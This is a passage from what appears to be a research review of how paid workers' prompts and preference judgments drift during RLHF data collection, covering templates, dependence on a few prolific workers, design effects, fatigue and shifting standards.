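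They warn that training on such data could reinforce a model's existing preferences. The study has an important limit for preference collection, though, because each thread stays with one picture. It shows how people rephrase a request, but it could not detect whether they stop making requests that go badly, such as asking for cinema showtimes.

### What happens when the model improves

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) compared the prompts people write for a weaker and a stronger model. In December 2023, the researchers gave 1,893 participants at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three systems: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a language model silently rewriting the prompts. Participants did not know which they had. The model processed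 each prompt without the previous ones, so these prompts are more like a worker's opening turns than follow-ups in a conversation.

People using DALL-E 3 without silent rewriting of their prompts wrote prompts that were 24% longer than those of people using DALL-E 2. They also built more on their own earlier attempts and produced pictures closer to the target. To find out why the pictures were closer, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts again on the other model. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 did better on DALL-E 3, which accounted for 51% of the total gain. The rest came from people writing different prompts when they had the better model. Silent rewriting was intended to help, but it removed 58% of the gain.

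The rerun also tests the two explanations for the Midjourney trends, that users were supplying missing detail or that they were adapting to the model. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 showed no detectable advantage over the others on DALL-E 2, although fuller prompts should help on any model if users were only supplying missing detail. The added detail seems to have helped only because the newer model could use it, so adding detail and adapting to the model may be, at least partly, the same behaviour.

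Jahani and colleagues also offer a small mathematical model of effort. A person with skill s puts effort x into a prompt for a model of capability θ. The quality of the result is 1 − e^(−θsx), and each unit of effort costs k. The effort that gives the best return is

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

They say that x* rises as the model improves, but in their formula this holds only while θs/k is below e, about 2.7. At that point, the best attainable quality is 63%. Beyond it, x* falls because a capable model gives a good result from a brief request. The units are arbitrary, so the 63% is not a prediction about real assistants, but in the formula, improvement can make prompts either longer or shorter.

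Chat prompts may show the second pattern. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action outright to leaving the model to infer it. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have learned how much the system can infer. But neither this study nor the experiment with DALL-E followed the same people through an upgrade. The two samples of prompts may differ because different people wrote them, and the DALL-E experiment compared different people over a single session of 25 minutes or less.

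### How much the same people change

Studies that do follow individuals find less change. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, tracked 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Across all users, simple factual lookups fell from 62% of tasks to 49%, while text generation rose from 6% to nearly 12%. Individuals mostly kept their habits, though the complexity of a person's messages rose by 6 to 10%. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large as changes within individuals, mainly because people who joined later used Copilot differently. Anyone looking only at the totals could easily have mistaken this change in the user base for learning.

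Heavy users also differed from light users in their earliest conversations. This supports the self-selection that Xu and colleagues found among red-teamers and casts doubt on comparisons between long-standing and recent users. An *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points for the same kind of task and 4 with further controls. Anthropic says this is consistent with learning by doing, but also notes that early users were different to begin with and that people who gave up are missing from the data.

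Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users tried 10 to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject over time, which could reflect a drift toward what works. But the share of tasks completed rose by only 0 to 2%, so it is unclear whether people were moving toward the assistant's strengths or just settling into routines. Averages could also hide opposite changes, since the mean might not move if half the users sought out hard requests and half avoided them.

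A model change can disrupt how users phrase requests. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied the requests of 7,955 people in WildChat, analyzing phrasing separately from task. A regular user settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request within about five sessions, but kept bringing new kinds of task, roughly two every three sessions. When 246 people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their first GPT-4 prompts differed from their last GPT-3.5 prompts much more than those last prompts differed from each other.

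This study comes closest to a before-and-after comparison of an upgrade, and it covers user turns on ordinary tasks. However, the users chose when to switch, possibly because they had a new kind of problem, and Zhu and colleagues did not compare them with similar people who stayed with GPT-3.5. Workers whose assistant changes every week without announcement may not notice the change or start exploring again.

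In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who talked to a chatbot over several sessions came to see it as more competent and useful, and they volunteered more about themselves. This happened with every version the researchers tested. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of people searching for information by chat, found that when a reply disappointed them, they adjusted their prompts quickly but may have elaborated on the same request more than they changed their approach.

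### Which incentives apply in helpfulness collection

None of these people were doing ordinary preference work, in which someone is paid to talk to an assistant and compare its replies. The red-teamers were told to make a bot fail, and the workers in *Adversarial NLI* earned extra money for making a model fail. The users of Midjourney and Copilot wanted the results for themselves. An ordinary preference worker has no personal use for a camping list and, in most cases, gets no bonus for exposing a bad one. A search found no published study that measures either direction of drift among such workers while their assistant changes. The older experiments show that paid workers can learn a model's faults within a few tasks, but whether they use that knowledge in ordinary work probably depends on their incentives.

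Pay by the task encourages workers to make requests that the assistant handles well, because finding faults takes time. Each confirmed error took workers a median of two to three minutes in *Adversarial NLI*, and Romero Diaz and colleagues spent more than 25 minutes on each success when working alone. A worker who earns nothing extra for a fault loses money by looking for one. A usable reply is also easier to follow up than a confused one, which helps when the conversation has to last several turns. Checks on agreement between workers further discourage difficult requests, since Bai and colleagues found that difficult conversations tended to get lower agreement scores.

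Workers paid by the hour lose less income by exploring, and boredom may make exploring attractive. Managers who keep the workers with the most sophisticated conversations encourage harder requests, as do researchers who ask for them outright. In HH-RLHF, most of the select group's comparisons came from people whom Anthropic had chosen for sophisticated dialogues, which encouraged harder requests, but paid by the task, which discouraged exploration. We therefore can't clearly predict from the project's design which way its user turns would have drifted.

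Workers who compare replies face a pressure that red-teamers and volunteers do not, because choosing between two replies is easier when one is clearly better. If the assistant gets a certain kind of request right with probability a, and its two replies succeed or fail independently, the chance that exactly one is right is 2a(1 − a). This is 50% when a is 0.5, but only 9.5% when a is 0.95 or 0.05. A worker looking for easy choices would therefore favour tasks the assistant gets right about half the time over those it does best or worst.

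Nobody appears to have tested this prediction. If it is right, workers' requests would get harder as the assistant improved, even if no worker was trying to expose a fault. For example, Ruth's requests for 50-word birthday messages are useful to her while one reply has 50 words and the other has 80. Once both replies reliably have 50, she has a reason to ask for something else.

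## Repeated templates and dependence on a few prolific workers

Workers have reason to reuse a request that leads to an easy choice. Once Ruth knows that word limits make two replies easy to tell apart, she can start the next conversation fastest by reusing her request with a word or two changed.

### Why pay per task rewards a template

Workers paid per task earn more per hour when they work faster. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic paid its MTurk red-teamers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, or about six minutes per conversation, and so earn $15 to $19 an hour. If a template saved a worker two minutes per conversation, she could finish three sets an hour and earn $22.50 to $28.50. The Upwork workers were paid $20 an hour, so using a template would not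 have raised their hourly pay.

Templates probably save workers effort mostly on opening turns, when they would otherwise have to come up with an idea. In follow-ups, they can respond to what the assistant has just written.

Faster workers also supply more of the data. Suppose one worker in ten uses templates and therefore works 50% faster, while everyone puts in the same hours. These workers then supply 14% of the conversations, so their requests shift the distribution of user turns more than they would if every worker supplied an equal share.

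Repetition is not always a fault. Ordinary users often repeat a task with small changes, such as asking for a cover letter, then a shorter one, then a warmer one. Each follow-up depends on the previous reply, whereas a worker using a template would send the question about basil whatever the assistant had written about orchids.

When a template is repeated across separate conversations, it helps to check whether the substitution changes what makes a reply good. Replacing orchids with basil changes the facts, but the two replies being compared will probably still differ in length, tone and number of tips, so the twentieth comparison adds little to the first. Asking the assistant to explain a mortgage to a child and then to a lawyer changes only a few words of the prompt, but the better reply for the child could be the worse one for the lawyer. Ruth's word limits are a borderline case. Birthday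 messages of 45, 50 and 60 words test much the same skill, but a team trying to find the length at which the assistant starts to miscount would want that series.

### The red-team templates

Ganguli and colleagues found that some red-teamers reused a single template, a one-line request for an offensive term with two slots to refill each time. A worker could run through many combinations without considering whether any was a useful attack. The researchers call this low-quality data and link it to the piece rate. In their documentation for the public dataset, they warn that many of the templated attacks are redundant, but they give no count.

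A few people also did most of the work. About 50 of the 324 workers made roughly 80% of the dataset's 38,961 attempts, averaging more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. If one of the 50 relied on a template, that template could appear in the data hundreds of times.

Some workers were also much better than others at getting harmful replies. Ganguli and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison of models, this time using a separate baseline for each worker, and their main conclusions held. This makes it less likely that a few skilled attackers distorted the ranking of the models, but the adjustment doesn't make the attacks more varied.

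This evidence comes from the messages workers wrote in an adversarial task. Anthropic randomly assigned workers to four types of model in three sizes without telling them which one they had, so a pattern that sometimes worked on any model was probably more useful to them than one tailored to a single model. The study does not measure templating in the helpfulness rounds of HH-RLHF, where Anthropic discouraged repetition.

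### When a model learns the worker

Dependence on a few writers can cause problems even if none of them uses a template. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva, Goldberg and Berant tested whether language models pick up the habits of the people who write their training examples. They trained BERT-base on each of three datasets that crowdworkers had written for ordinary tasks. One of these, MNLI, is a natural language inference dataset, and the other two contain multiple-choice questions.

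| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without annotator IDs | Accuracy with IDs | Change in accuracy on unseen annotators, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Telling the model who had written each example raised its accuracy on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The model could also often identify prolific annotators from their text alone. Geva and colleagues measured this with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed examples and false attributions. The model scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top CommonsenseQA annotators and 0.8 for a person who had written 24% of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for the top MNLI annotators.

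For the last column of the table, Geva and colleagues removed five less prolific annotators from the training data, tested the model on their examples, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. They did this with five different groups per dataset. Accuracy on OpenBookQA fell every time. The CommonsenseQA results varied too much between runs to support a firm conclusion.

Geva and colleagues tested whether models did worse on unseen annotators only because those annotators had written harder questions. They held out each of the five most prolific annotators in turn, then moved 10 to 30% of that person's examples into the training set, keeping its size constant. On the two question-answering datasets, accuracy on the person's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points. Training on a few of someone's examples would not help that much if their questions were just difficult.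 Accuracy on MNLI barely changed, which the researchers suggest may be because that dataset is much larger and less dominated by a few people.

Preference data offers less opportunity for this shortcut. Geva's annotators wrote text with the correct answer in mind, so their phrasing could reveal it. In a comparison, both replies follow the same user turn, so the worker's phrasing in that turn cannot by itself reveal which reply they preferred. To exploit phrasing, a preference model would have to identify Ruth from her turn and also have learned that she likes short replies.

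In tests, preference models have been only slightly less accurate at predicting the choices of labelers they weren't trained on. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers divided their labelers into five groups, trained preference models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of unseen labelers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they had trained on. Because the labelers mostly judged replies to customers' prompts, the test measures how well a model predicts a new labeler's taste but not how well it handles questions that labeler would ask.

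In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied individual preferences in Community Alignment, the dataset with 3,603 annotators described earlier. Annotators differed most on whether they preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists. Most disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them. Movva and colleagues trained a general model on the less active half of the annotators, then adjusted only this preference for each of the more active annotators, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved AUC, a measure of how well the model separates chosen replies from rejected ones, by at most 1.1%. Adjusting more preferences might have helped more.

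Both results concern labels on ordinary tasks. Geva's results are a reason to test on held-out workers who wrote their own user turns in a preference collection, but a search found no test that did so.

### What concentration costs statistically

Even if no model ever recognises Ruth, her 500th turn says less about what people ask than a stranger's first. The usual measure of this loss is the *design effect*, which *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish:

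effective turns = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

N is the total number of turns, m is the number of turns per worker, and r is the share of all variation that comes from differences between workers, which measures how much a worker's turns resemble each other. Every turn counts in full when r is 0, and all of a worker's turns together count as one when r is 1.

In this invented example, a project wants to know what share of user turns contain a word limit, and the true share is 10%. With r = 0.05, individual workers' rates would typically differ from 10% by about 7 percentage points, which is not an extreme spread.

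| Workforce | Total turns | Design effect | Effective turns | Standard error of the share, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 workers, 20 turns each | 10,000 | 1.95 | about 5,130 | 0.4 |
| 20 workers, 500 turns each | 10,000 | 25.95 | about 385 | 1.5 |
| The same 20 workers, 1,000 turns each | 20,000 | 50.95 | about 393 | 1.5 |

Doubling the work of the 20 people adds about eight effective turns. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a study of repeated ratings by language models, points out that the effective number from one source cannot exceed 1/r. Here that limit is 20 effective turns per worker, or 400 for the whole group. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to find how many judgments a given effective number requires. For one worker with r = 0.05, 10 effective turns require 19 actual turns, while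 19 effective turns require 361.

The formula assumes that everyone writes the same number of turns, but they rarely do. Suppose 10,000 turns come from 300 workers, with 50 writing 160 each and the other 250 writing eight each, roughly the imbalance among Anthropic's red-teamers. Setting m to the plain average of 33 turns per worker gives about 3,820 effective turns. But a turn picked at random probably comes from a prolific worker, so m should be the average weighted by output, about 130, which gives only about 1,350 effective turns. The same weighting raises the average document length in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) from 15 sentences to 26.

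Several other assumptions matter in preference collection:

- How much a worker writes must be unrelated to what she writes. Among the red-teamers whom Xu and colleagues studied, people who went on to do more tasks were already more successful on their first.
- Any two turns by the same worker must be equally similar, whether she wrote them a minute or a month apart. A worker who uses a template for one afternoon and then drops it breaks this assumption, as does one whose habits drift.
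- Workers must be independent of each other. A shared Slack channel can make 30 people resemble one another, and the formula then understates the loss.
- The workers must stand in for a larger population. If a team only wants to describe what these 20 people wrote, it loses nothing.

The value of r also depends on the property being measured. Workers may differ greatly in how often they set word limits but hardly at all in how often they ask about food. Even with the right r, 385 measures how precisely an average is estimated, not how useful the data is for training. A preference model can learn a lot from 500 different questions by one person, but it would learn much less from 500 fillings of one template. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) therefore applies the same formula to test prompts, treating each template as the cluster. With 25 prompts per template and a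 correlation of 0.1, the effective sample is about 29% of the nominal one. The paper also notes that using the effective number in an ordinary binomial calculation is only an approximation.

### How to find templates

An analyst needs worker identifiers and dates, and should start with opening turns, counting each conversation's opening only once.

A near-duplicate search finds the most obvious repeated templates. It breaks each turn into overlapping sequences of, say, three words and measures the fraction of distinct sequences that two turns share. "Give me five tips for keeping orchids alive" and the same sentence about basil share four of their eight distinct sequences, a score of 0.5. A cut-off of 0.8, which might suit long documents, would miss them. A lower cut-off catches more templates, but also greetings, stock phrases such as "can you help me with", and messages that a worker sent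 again after a technical fault. Long pasted texts also cause false alarms, because two turns containing the same Wikipedia article score as near-duplicates even if one asks for a summary and the other for a quotation.

Slot-pattern matching means searching for a fixed frame around changing words, such as "Give me five tips for keeping ___ alive". Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, used a simple version on 14 language-understanding datasets. They looked for repeated patterns of two or more words in the instructions' example questions, merged similar patterns and kept the most common one. They then searched the workers' questions for that pattern, allowing for synonyms.

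Parmar and colleagues found that workers often repeat patterns from the examples in their instructions, which is a common source of false alarms about templates. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, about 36% of the example questions began "What is the name", as did about 59% of the questions that workers wrote. Across all 14 datasets, the dominant pattern covered 73% of the examples and about 61% of the collected data. For two of the datasets, they also compared questions written with and without examples, and the pattern was much rarer without them. These were ordinary writing tasks, but the finding applies readily to user turns. Before attributing a pattern to a worker, an analyst should look for it in the instructions, in messages from managers and in other workers' turns.

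Matching words will miss a worker who repeats a topic in different words, for example by asking for tips on orchids and then writing "What do ferns need to survive indoors?" Embeddings can catch this because they represent texts as lists of numbers, with similar meanings close together. The analyst measures how tightly each worker's turns cluster and compares this with equally large samples of other workers' turns from the same round. Clustering everyone's turns together is less informative. Ganguli and colleagues found a group of 916 attacks that tried to obtain personal information, but the grouping alone doesn't show whether one person or a hundred wrote them.

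Embedding clusters tend to follow subject matter, so a nurse who asks many different medical questions can look repetitive, while someone who applies one template to orchids, tax returns and football may not. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found this problem in written explanations by four annotators. A classifier identified the writer from a single raw embedding 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Removing much of the content raised this to about 57%, and averaging 50 explanations by the same person raised it to 96%. Batches of turns are therefore much more informative than single ones. But these annotators were recognisable from their ordinary habits, so an identifiable style does not prove that someone is using a template.

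The easiest check is to count how many different three-word openings a worker uses in a fixed number of turns, perhaps 50. The number of turns has to be the same for every worker, because someone who writes 300 turns will repeat more openings than someone who writes 20. Polite phrasing causes false alarms, since a worker can begin every request with "Could you please" and never ask for the same thing twice. The check also misses templates in which the changing word comes first.

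All four methods need a baseline for the repetition that would occur anyway. Chen and colleagues obtained one by shuffling the annotators' names among explanations of the same item 5,000 times, and the real differences in style were much larger than those in the shuffled data. For user turns, an analyst could shuffle worker identifiers within each round and broad subject, then read, in date order, the turns of workers whose scores still stand out. If a worker used a pattern from her first day, she brought the habit with her, but if her openings narrowed over several weeks, she may have learned that the pattern benefits her.

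## Fatigue and changing standards over a session and over weeks

A worker's openings can also narrow because she is tired or bored. Ruth's requests already get shorter around four in the afternoon. Suppose that by week 5 they are shorter in the mornings too. She may be tired or bored with the project, and a good night's sleep would help only with the tiredness. She may have learned with practice to ask in ten words for what used to take thirty. Or a month of better replies may have raised her standards, although this would more naturally make her requests longer.

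Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern:

| | Tiredness within a session | Boredom over weeks | Practice | A raised standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message length | Falls during the day, recovers after rest | Falls from week to week, even first thing in the morning | Falls early on, with no loss of detail | Steady, or rises as requests become more demanding |
| Conversation length | Shorter late in the day | Close to the minimum she can submit | Little change | Longer if she asks for corrections, shorter if she gives up |
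| Variety | Falls late in the day | Falls, unless she amuses herself with odd requests | Falls slightly as she settles on a method | Little change |
| Response time | Erratic: slow, or very quick if she stops reading | Falls as she reads less | Falls steeply, then levels off | Rises if she reads more critically |
| Choices between replies | More random late in the day | More random all day | At least as consistent as before | Different for the same old pairs, at any hour |

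Response time is the least useful row because a worker can get faster under three of the four explanations. The row on rest is more useful because only fatigue should ease after a break.

### Tiredness within a session

*Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit* (Singer, Ferrara and colleagues, 2016) studied how people's writing changes during a sitting. The researchers grouped around 40 million comments from April 2015 into sessions, each made up of one person's comments with no gap longer than an hour. After accounting for differences between people and between session lengths, they found that each comment was about 2% shorter than the one before, used slightly simpler language and drew about 6% fewer replies. At that rate, the tenth comment in a session is about 17% shorter than the first. The trend disappeared when the researchers shuffled the comments within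 each session.

They also found that longer sessions began with longer comments. Comparing the average first message with the average tenth would therefore understate the decline, because only long sessions have a tenth message and the people in them started out writing more.

This evidence comes from ordinary writing, but the writers were volunteers talking to other people. Singer and colleagues mention mental fatigue, boredom and hostile replies as possible causes. Later comments may also come deeper in an argument, where short answers are normal. That would be an effect of the history h, so the opening turns of a preference collection would avoid it.

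The rest of the evidence on sessions comes from labeling tasks. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories. Only 18 workers (0.7%) were more than ten percentage points less accurate on the second 100 pictures than on the first. Nine of them still passed the dataset's attention checks.

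The individual curves differ widely. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy around the halfway point and then recovered completely. An average over the session would mostly hide that drop. Mou and colleagues used three such curves to simulate experts for a system that decides when to consult a human. They chose those three workers because their accuracy declined, so the results for that system don't show how common fatigue is. Mou and colleagues' count of 18 suggests that large declines are rare, at least for a short and easy task.

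The evidence on whether fatigue changes professionals' decisions is mixed. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, analysed 26,501 loan applications at a bank and found that officers approved fewer around midday than early or late in the day. They interpret this as tired officers defaulting to refusal, the easier option. But hours of work alone would not explain why approvals recovered by late afternoon. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found no evidence of the effect in medical judgements at a national telephone advice service. They note that most of the supporting evidence comes from patterns researchers noticed in existing records, without committing to an analysis in advance.

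Researchers sometimes offer fatigue as an explanation without testing it. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), a study of how task design affects labels for offensive language, suggests that boredom and fatigue may have made labels worse in the second half of the task, but it did not check for either.

### Months of writing about pictures

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) is the best evidence that paid writing can stay good for a long time. It followed MTurk workers on three tasks: writing five to ten short descriptions of a picture, writing and answering questions about pictures, and checking other people's questions and answers. The busiest 1% of workers on the description task each put in an estimated 45 eight-hour days.

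| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Accuracy of questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Agreement with the majority when checking | 88.1% | 89.0% |
| Share of two-word sequences that were distinct, in descriptions | 82.4% | 78.4% |
| Share of two-word sequences that were distinct, in questions | 60.7% | 54.0% |

Accuracy barely changed, and variety fell a little. Most workers were steady, but about 7% of the describers and 2% of the question writers ended up reusing generic sentences that would be true of almost any picture. Reviewers would still have marked those sentences correct, so the repetition showed up only in the measure of variety. Reviewers would likewise miss the repetition if a worker sent an assistant the same reasonable question every day, because each question would be acceptable on its own.

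Hata and colleagues placed each worker's tasks on a common scale running from that worker's first task to their last, so people leaving the project could not produce a trend in the averages. However, the accuracy figures cover only workers who completed at least 100 tasks, which excludes anyone who got bored and quit sooner.

The researchers then tested whether workers do just enough to get paid. They gave 1,134 people a checking task and randomly set the accuracy needed for acceptance at 70% or 96%. Some workers could see their current score and others could not. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group, so workers were not less careful when the threshold was low. The high threshold did make people leave. Of the 267 workers who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped once they fell below it. A manager who raised the threshold midway through a project would therefore see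 better averages even if no worker had improved.

The median describer in the analysis completed 349 tasks, close to the roughly 300 conversations estimated earlier for an MTurk worker in Anthropic's select group. The main difference is that each task came with a new picture to describe, while a preference worker has to think of her own subject. Boredom may therefore affect her openings more than it affected these descriptions.

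Some evidence also suggests that people write more as they get used to a machine. *Discourse Behavior of Older Adults Interacting With a Dialogue Agent* (2019) analysed the conversations of nine older adults over repeated sessions. Their average turn grew longer from one interaction to the next (a correlation of 0.81), and the trend was strong in five of the nine participants. It appeared on medium and hard topics but not on easy ones. The study is unusually relevant because it measured ordinary user turns, but nine people are too few to support firm conclusions about crowdworkers who have had hundreds of conversations.

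### Longer runs of the same label

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, report the clearest recent decline in agreement between annotators over a long labelling project. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, gave 3,565 tweets labels such as positive, negative or neutral, mostly in seven batches of 500. Their kappa score (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

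They also counted how many times in a row each student gave the same label, since someone who isn't paying attention might keep pressing the same button. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two students and weak for the third.

These runs are short enough for chance to matter. If a student judges each tweet independently, and p is the share of tweets that get a particular label, the expected average run is

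1 / (1 − Σp²)

where the sum covers all the labels. In the final dataset, about 43% of tweets are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average run of 1.6 with no autopilot at all. A batch with a 60/30/10 split would give 1.85. Part of the increase could therefore come from later batches containing a less even mix of tweets. Runs of five or more also became more common, but they would do so for the same reason. A better test would shuffle each student's labels within a batch and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

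The fall in agreement has other possible explanations. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. In the first two batches the students worked less than a day apart on average, but by the seventh they were more than 20 days apart, and the later batches overlapped with deadlines and exam preparation. Abdulmumin and colleagues regard the time gap as the strongest predictor of agreement. But time gaps, batches and exams all changed together, so the data can't show how much of the decline came from tiredness.

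### Getting faster without getting worse

The same students' median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. Most of this speedup came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement dropped most after their speed had levelled off. They spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

Other projects show similar practice effects on labels. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), people sped up over roughly their first 25 tweets. Workers studied by Hata and colleagues went from 4.5 seconds per check to under 3.4, with no loss of accuracy. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), audits found that labels for summaries improved as annotators became familiar with the guidelines, although quality on another task went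 up and down.

Most workers speed up with experience, so a manager who flags workers for speeding up would flag most of the experienced ones. The timing is more useful. A gain in speed in the first hour or two probably comes from practice, while a sudden gain in week 4, together with shorter requests, deserves a closer look.

### How a raised standard could change choices

After a month of good replies, a worker may judge everything more harshly. That alone would not change how she compares two replies, because lowering both scores by one point leaves the gap between them the same.

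Her new standard changes her choices only if it changes the gap she sees between two replies. She might start to care more about accuracy and less about length. Or two poor replies might now look almost equally bad to her, as Bai and colleagues' remark about changed expectations would require. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if the gap shrinks from two points to one, her chance of picking the better reply falls from 88% to 73%.

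A tired worker who judges carefully 60% of the time and picks at random otherwise would also choose the better reply in about 73% of cases. Choices on other pairs can help distinguish tiredness from a raised standard, because random picking affects every kind of pair, while a raised standard should mainly affect pairs of poor replies.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas came from an AI system. The seventh was written by a human and was the same both times, which the participants did not know in advance. This repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher out of 10 the second time, a difference that could easily be chance, so the result gives no sign that seeing more ideas made people stricter. The importance people gave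 to qualities such as originality and clarity was also stable.

Individual ratings were much less stable. Reliability between the two occasions was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their score. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points to be confidently considered a real change. Showing Ruth a single old pair of packing lists again would therefore reveal very little about her standards. The study also provides little evidence about exposure to a better assistant, since it was not designed to make the AI's ideas better than the repeated idea.

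*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used many hidden repeats instead of one. Two annotators labelled passages from research papers, including whether they found them annoying. One kept the original label on 61 of 80 repeats and the other on 67. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, whereas tiredness would have produced a trend within the day, so this looks more like a change of standard between sessions, though in only one person.

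Standards can also change because people discover what they care about while grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), people who graded a language model's outputs added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted old criteria to fit what the model did. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found something similar but questioned whether the criteria had really changed or people were just reacting to the outputs in front of them. The last few items can also affect a score. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they gave texts lower subjectivity scores after a run of very subjective ones.

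People may also start to notice smaller faults as large ones become rare. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted dots into blue and purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. Similarly, a worker who seldom sees the assistant invent a cinema programme any more might start to treat a vague sentence as a serious fault.

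However, the effect is not dependable. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, rarity can shift people's standards in either direction, depending partly on whether they are told after each answer if they were right. Preference workers usually don't get this feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study using pictures of skin lesions, people without such feedback widened the rare category only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. All of these results are about how people assign labels.

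### Strain and careless answers in preference data

Two papers from 2026 apply similar ideas directly to RLHF. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that workers under prolonged stress may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If 20% of comparisons come from strained workers, and strain raises their chance of choosing such a reply by 15 percentage points, the overall chance rises by 3 points (0.20 × 15). A reply that would otherwise win 50% of its comparisons then wins 53%. Collecting more comparisons does not remove the shift, because it is always in the same direction.

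The paper contains no data from human raters, and its numbers are illustrative. It presents a hypothesis, an audit procedure and a plan for a pilot study. The pilot would measure the emotional style of replies from three versions of an open model. It could test whether the style measures work, but not whether a worker's state caused any difference in style. Testing the main prediction, that the preference for validating replies grows with exposure to distressing material, would require companies' records of individual workers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most evidence of strain comes from content moderation. The closest equivalent in preference collection is probably red-teaming, where workers spend their days reading harmful replies.

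Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite earlier behavioural research to say that time pressure encourages snap judgements. They also discuss *satisficing*, or settling for an answer that is good enough, and propose to detect it by showing people the same two replies in the opposite order. Their experiments test other kinds of consistency.

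Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, in which the same person scored identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same polite answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person probably had no real preference. This shows that labels can be very unstable, but the researchers did not relate the instability to how long people had been working, so it is not evidence of fatigue.

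### A test for user turns

Most of these measurements concern labels on items that someone else chose. The studies of Reddit comments and picture descriptions cover writing, and the study of older adults covers conversation with a machine, but none of them involves people comparing an assistant's replies for pay. The claim that tired preference workers write worse user turns is therefore largely an inference, though a reasonable one, because inventing a good question takes more effort than clicking on the better of two answers. The claim could still be wrong, because workers can stop when they are tired, and most of the people who described pictures for months hardly got worse.

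A company could test whether tiredness makes workers' opening messages worse. It would keep the assistant unchanged and pay workers by the hour. In a random half of each worker's sessions, the interface would offer a paid 20-minute break after the fifteenth conversation. The worker would then have ten more conversations. Judges who did not know when each opening was written would rate how specific and thoughtful it was. If openings were longer and better after a break than at the same point in sessions without one, tiredness had been making them worse.

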